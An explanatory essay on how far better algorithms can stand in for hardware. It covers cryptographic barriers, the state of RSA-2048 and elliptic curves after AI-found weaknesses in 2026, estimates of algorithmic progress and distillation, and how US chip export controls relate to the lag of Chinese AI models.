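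The argument replaces the function with a huge random table that everyone may consult. Two people who talk only in public can get a shared secret from the table only by both looking up the same entries. An eavesdropper who hears the conversation can work out which entries those are likely to be and look them up too. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody showed that the eavesdropper never needs more than about the square of the number of look-ups the honest parties make. Merkle's puzzles already force the eavesdropper to make about that many, so no scheme that uses the function only as a black box can do substantially better.

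This helps explain why public-key cryptography depends on a few problems with a rich mathematical structure, such as factoring and elliptic curves. That structure can also help attackers.

The black-box condition is an assumption, and in 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg got round a related barrier by dropping it. They were working on identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as their public key. Dan Boneh and others had proved in 2008 that it cannot be built in a black-box way from trapdoor permutations, the family of functions to which RSA belongs. In 2012 Periklis Papakonstantinou, Charles Rackoff and Yevgeniy Vahlis proved a similar result for the groups of numbers used in Diffie and Hellman's method.

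Döttling and Garg nevertheless built identity-based encryption from Diffie and Hellman's assumption. In their scheme, the sender encrypts a small program that carries out the Diffie-Hellman arithmetic, and the recipient runs it without seeing inside. To write that program, the sender needs the actual steps of the arithmetic, which a black box would hide. The earlier proofs remain correct because they covered only constructions that treat the arithmetic as a black box. The scheme is far too slow for practical use. It does not overcome Impagliazzo and Rudich's barrier, because Diffie and Hellman's assumption already provides a key exchange.

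### RSA-2048 in December 2026

RSA-2048 is widely considered safe from anything but an advanced future quantum computer (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). No theorem supports this. The belief rests on capable people having studied factoring for about 350 years without finding a fast method. The 350-year figure comes from *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post on SMBlog by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin.

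In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, breaking a record for factoring on ordinary computers that had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). According to *Is RSA broken?*, both men ran an established method, the number field sieve, on graphics processors (GPUs), and Weis used about 30 GPU-years of computing. They improved the method's engineering but not its mathematics.

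The same site extrapolates from the method's known rate of growth that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. That is 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. The extrapolation ignores memory and other practical obstacles, but even if it is off by a factor of ten either way, nobody will break RSA-2048 with this method by buying more chips. A classical attack would need a better algorithm, and better algorithms also let AI developers do more with the chips they have.

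Smaller keys are much closer to being broken. RSA-1024, which is already obsolete, would take only about 30 times the work of RSA-896. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to reduce the resources needed for an attack. An attacker may not even have to factor the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit keys in some uses. The claim that RSA-2048 cannot be broken is therefore stronger than the claim that nobody can factor a 2,048-bit number, and the evidence for it is weaker.

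In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people, and the German cybersecurity agency began a review, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). But the result Anthropic published on 30 November concerned a different kind of cryptography. Its AI had found a new quantum attack on two "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to survive quantum computers and rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. It exists only as mathematics, and no engineering could make it practical.

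A more serious warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected codes in current use. The agency did not name the weakened codes, but it listed algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noted that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. The agency also accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, and 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems. Valsorda concluded that the curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no advance in quantum computers.

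Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, so the statement does not show whether RSA is affected. Both companies are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

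Other evidence points to elliptic curves. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the research had not compromised RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. The main evidence against this comes from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He may have been giving simple advice rather than describing the discovery, because the new standards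 replace both.

On public evidence, the claim about RSA-2048 has held so far, but the equivalent claim about 256-bit elliptic curves appears to have failed. Both rested on many experts having tried and found nothing. Standard ratings put the curves at 128 bits of security and RSA-2048 at about 112, so breaking a curve should have taken 65,000 times as much work. In 2005 the NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves, according to SMBlog. The curves seem to have been broken first despite their higher rating, so the ratings deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

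Expert review has also missed other weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme under evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK had survived two years of expert scrutiny before the AI found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. RSA's record is stronger evidence, because few people had used or studied HAWK and many more have studied factoring, but neither record is much help in predicting what a new kind of searcher will find.

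Outsiders also have less evidence here than they do with chips. TechInsights could buy a Huawei phone and cut open its processor, but a secret factoring method leaves no product to examine. Anyone can check a published factorisation by multiplying, as with the two primes Weis printed on his website in *RSA-896* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods, and GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years. The best sign that American officials knew of no break in RSA is that the NSA was still recommending it, if only as a stopgap, for the country's most sensitive systems. This is evidence only of what they knew on 2 December, not of what other governments have found.

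## How far better algorithms replace chips in AI

Claims that AI requires a specific input are usually about the amount of computing power. Someone estimates how many operations it took to train the best models, counts the chips a developer owns, and concludes that the developer cannot match those models. Like Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years, this reasoning assumes that methods stay the same, but AI developers improve theirs every year. How long such a claim holds depends on how fast the methods improve and who benefits from the improvements.

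### Effective compute and the time needed to catch up

Developers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Forecasters combine hardware and method in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less computation a method needs than a baseline method to reach the same result. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model should be about as good as one trained with three times as many operations using the baseline method.

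Suppose that a leader trains a model today with G times as much compute as a follower has. The follower's hardware stays the same, but its algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years its effective compute has grown by g^t. It can match the leader's model when g^t = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

catch-up time in years = ln G / ln g

With a threefold gain each year, closing a tenfold gap takes ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.303 / 1.099, or 2.1 years. The table gives this time in months for the rates that researchers have proposed.

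| Yearly efficiency gain | Tenfold compute gap | Hundredfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

A tenfold gap is a realistic case. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. The time needed to close a gap grows with the gap's logarithm, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. The follower catches up sooner if it also buys more chips. If its hardware grows fourfold a year and its efficiency sixfold, its effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and the tenfold gap closes in about nine months.

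### Estimates of the yearly gain

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. They found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a similar rate of 3.5 times a year from the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

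The figure of 6 is also from Epoch AI, this time working with Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that covered finished models and did not depend on any single test. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. They then assumed that

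capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same recipe for several sizes of model in each generation, so differences in capability within a generation came from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

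The estimate depends almost entirely on k, which measures how much extra compute helps. If it helps little, algorithms must have caused most of the progress. The second Llama generation gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4, while the third gave 0.12 and a gain of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the third-generation result but had no good reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

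The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours slowing AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models released between 2023 and 2025 and a published index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, the researcher found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any earlier one, then fitted a line through them. In the median of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data put the factor at about 60.

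Critics objected that some developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next ordinary model to match it looks like a breakthrough. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach a score of 45, and an Anthropic model matched it about a week later with far less compute. The line for that score implies a 30,000-fold gain a year, though nobody had improved the algorithms by that much in a week. MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the two that critics had named. The weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

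Both figures have other problems. Developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks on which they will be compared. Newer models also "reason" at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. And the method selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so it also selects models whose compute was underestimated. MIRI forecast a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. One critic of the method, asked how far the compute needed for a particular score would fall over the following year, gave a similar forecast of about 13-fold.

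### Reaching yesterday's frontier and passing today's

MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a result falls after someone first achieves it. This is the right rate for judging a claim that a developer can't reach a fixed level, such as the quality of last year's best model, but not a claim that the developer can't take the lead.

In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explained why a follower can keep improving without getting closer to the leader. If both benefit equally from the same algorithmic improvement, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Suppose the leader has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. After a year in which both gain sixfold, they have 600 and 60, so the follower has nearly reached the leader's position from a year earlier. The time lag never shrinks, and Epoch thinks this is roughly why Chinese developers have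 neither caught up with American ones nor fallen far behind.

To catch up, the follower has to improve faster than the leader, and if it is only slightly faster, closing the gap takes a long time. If the follower's efficiency grew eightfold a year while the leader's grew sixfold, a tenfold gap would take eight years to close (ln 10 / ln(8/6)).

Epoch considered whether companies that trail the leaders could out-invent them. A shortage of chips pushes a company to try risky ideas, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas takes compute, and leading companies spend more on experiments than on anything else. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern language model, the rules for scaling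 it up and the first reasoning models.

Copying an AI advance is easier than inventing one. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut and with little public information. The team's system scored 80 on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90, and by Epoch's estimate it used about half the compute. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. Followers also need months for a new training run while the leader keeps working. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not saved them the cost of research.

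### Training on a stronger model's answers

Epoch thinks followers gain most from what developers loosely call distillation, in which followers train their own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. In the original, stricter sense, the smaller model learns from all the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to possible next words, which outsiders usually cannot see.

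Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to distill its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models in more than 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, 10 million exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

The table shows how much of R1's ability carried over to smaller models, which DeepSeek built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Model size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in use at one time. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

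| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches the original on MATH but scores almost a third lower on GPQA. Judged by MATH alone, distillation would appear to replace nearly all of the compute. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute severalfold across a broader range of tasks, though the evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training method.

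Even a factor of three would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, and at a sixfold yearly gain the follower would trail by 8 months instead of 15. Ho and colleagues' estimate does not already include this gain, because they left out distilled models. MIRI included them, which is one reason its figures are higher.

A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader, which can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Distillation alone cannot produce a good reasoning model, because such a model has to learn by trial and error on many problems, which takes additional compute. Epoch concluded that followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier, but did not rule it out.

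### Methods that work better at larger scale

The Transformer, the most important improvement of the past decade, helps large developers more than small ones, although the catch-up formula assumes that a better method helps both equally. It is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at a range of sizes and compared the compute they needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a modest standard of accuracy and 29 times as much at a stricter one. At the amounts of compute in use in 2017, they estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times. Other improvements, such as a better rule for adjusting the model during training, helped equally at every scale.

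This also affects the estimate of 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, gives a simple example in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the usual calculation would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, though nobody had improved them. The post estimates that improvements to the core method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take more than eight years to close. The estimate excludes gains from better data, which may matter more, and the post's author acknowledges having no experience training language models.

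The post also describes a way to double-count gains. Suppose a company's chips do 60 percent of the work they could. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Engineers then bring it back to 60, which they can reasonably call a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But if an analyst has already counted all the new chips as extra compute, multiplying by 1.5 as well would count the same gain twice.

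In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these give a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take more than three and a half years to close. Their models were about a million times smaller than the frontier models of 2025, so they would have missed much of the benefit of any method that works better at scale. Their result is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's progress, but it is a reason for caution in applying a rate measured on the largest models to a developer with few chips.

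Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the distortion is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he uses invented numbers to compare two ways of measuring a year's progress. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Last year's method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new method seems 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new method at last year's scale, the gain is only 2.5 times. A tenfold efficiency gap would close in 23 months at the higher rate and 30 at the lower. Davidson considers the distortion small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their compute does not grow much in that time. This reasoning applies to companies at the frontier, but a developer that can't buy chips for several years falls further below the scale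 for which others design their methods.

### Research under a compute cap

Peter Barnett of MIRI studied how much compute researchers had needed to find algorithmic improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

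Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Half would also have been possible on eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that leading companies were using in 2024. The inventors of the Transformer trained every model in their paper on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which people could check without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that export controls on chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. He would like governments to be able to slow AI, so he might have wanted the controls to work.

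These discoveries took more compute than he counted, because he could not include failed experiments, earlier work the papers built on, or later tests at larger scale. Companies such as OpenAI and Google also keep many of their methods secret. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

Among algorithmic innovations that needed significant computation to develop, the amount needed also grew 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett calculated that if the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A cap on computation that would have blocked few discoveries in 2017 could therefore block many more by 2028.

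Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further and assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. In their model, new ideas also become harder to find as the old ones accumulate. Over time, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when researchers run more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency. OpenAI's own spending plans imply slower compute growth after about 2028. Applying the model to those plans moves the projected date at which AI can complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033.

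If they are right, the yearly gain in the catch-up formula depends partly on how many chips the world's researchers have. A single follower can get around this by reading what others publish, but that would not work if everyone's compute stopped growing. However, the assumption that only experiments matter is a strong one, and they made it partly to keep the mathematics simple.

### When a fixed input sets a ceiling

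Economists have a standard way of describing how far one input can replace another. The constant-elasticity production function, applied to AI research, is

output = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

K is research compute, L is research labour, done by people or AI systems, and w is the weight on compute. Output is the amount of effective research done in a year. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by 2 percent.

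When σ is below 1, r is negative, so if labour grows while compute stays fixed, L^r shrinks towards zero and only the compute term is left. If the two weights are equal and each input starts at one unit, output cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 16 for σ = 0.8.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
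| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 | None |

In this model, the claim that something "cannot be done without compute" is true whenever σ is at most 1, because no compute then means no output. Above 1, researchers with no compute could still produce something. With a fixed amount of compute, output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. At σ = 1, each further gain in output takes ever more labour, but output has no limit.

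Small differences in σ matter a great deal. Someone who believes σ is 0.5 expects a million extra AI researchers to double the pace of research, while someone who believes it is 0.8 expects a 14-fold increase. Both would say that compute is a bottleneck. Even at 0.5, the ceiling limits how much research is done each year, but discoveries still accumulate, so a developer doing less research each year can reach the same results later.

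The weights can also change. If researchers found ways of working that cut the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.25, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4 at σ = 0.5, and from 16 to 256 at σ = 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar idea to human labour. In its model, the elasticity between research tasks is below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, but the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves.

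Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. They compared this change with the change in compute per employee and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, far above 1, which implies that labour and compute readily replace each other.

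They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, which have been growing. Under that assumption, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the price of each has risen faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

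So the same 27 observations (one for each company in each year) support both no ceiling at all and the lowest possible ceiling. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between these results, and their data would not justify a choice. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong". Any confident claim that compute will or will not stop AI from speeding up its own development relies on a number that nobody has managed to measure.

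### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

The best recent evidence about how much compute a frontier model needs came from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which trains such models. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and many had used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

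The figure covers the later stages of training as well as pre-training, but "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The disclosure also casts some doubt on the rates above 3, because Ho et al. and MIRI both relied on outsiders' estimates of training compute.

Some laws start regulating models at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, in effect claiming that dangerous models need at least that much. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

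A training run of 10^26 FLOP is large, but many organisations could afford one. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the run would take 28 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 93 million at 30 percent of full speed. At $3 per chip-hour, 93 million chip-hours would cost roughly $280 million. At the same 30 percent, about 43,000 H100s could finish the run in three months.

Anthropic spends far more than that on compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 3 percent of that quarter's total. The rest pays for serving customers and for other work, including the experiments from which its researchers learn to train models cheaply. Kaplan still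 calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A competitor that knew Anthropic's methods could train a similar model with a small fraction of Anthropic's chips, but it would need many more chips to discover those methods on its own.

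## What limits on AI chips were expected to do, and what happened

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, in the belief that a country short of computing power cannot keep up in AI. Most of these chips come from one American company, Nvidia, which designs them and pays TSMC to make them, so the US government can limit the supply largely by restricting one company's sales. It has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times.

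People generally expected that without the chips, Chinese companies would fall behind, but few claimed that they could not train good models. The dispute is therefore about how long the delay is and how much of it the controls caused.

### What people predicted

American officials seldom said how far behind they expected China to fall. Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. He didn't name a level or a date, so his statement can't be tested against what happened.

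People later treated estimates of China's current lag in AI as forecasts, as if the lag would stay the same. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called a lag of six to eight months the "conventional wisdom", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

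Forecasts about chips were more definite. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report in favour of the controls. The report judged it "virtually impossible" for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to close the gap with Nvidia, and said that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

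The conclusion has held so far, but the hundredfold comparison is hard to reconcile with later estimates. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. A hundred times Huawei's figure would be 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's. Nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast, but a forecaster who took the sentence literally would have greatly underestimated how much a very large Chinese effort could produce.

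In 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" about the American chip controls because Huawei could match rivals by bundling its chips into clusters, TechCentral reported. That August, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both were speaking for a company that sells such chips.

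Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecast that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips was unreliable and poorly documented. It also forecast that when they could not get Western chips, they would train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

### How far behind Chinese models have been

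Epoch AI has the longest continuous measurement of the lag, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The lag on a given day is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. Scores within one point count as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag had grown to 14 months by then.

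On this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. By then, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was about eight months old.

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones closed, so this is roughly the gap between the two countries.

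The choice of tests matters as much as the method. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it matched models only two months old.

CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance. Two of them used unpublished questions, and these produced some of the largest gaps between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored between 96 and 97 percent, within a few points of GPT-5.5. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times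 the odds of solving a given task.

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages, and that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking while costing 40 percent less. Fedasiuk published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

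The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used two indexes to calculate how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 lagged behind US models. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, it scored between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to short coding tasks and work by AI agents, where Kimi K3 was strong. Epoch's index included research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

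Government testers also found Kimi K3's performance uneven. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave it 41 tasks that required turning known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

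The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked this pattern to accusations that Moonshot had distilled its model from Anthropic's. It also reports that the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

| Date | What the evaluators compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
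| From January 2026 | Best open and closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests DeepSeek reported | 2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Percentages like these shrink as a test becomes easier. If the leader answers 97 percent of questions correctly and the follower 94 percent, the gap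 is about 3 percent, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes.

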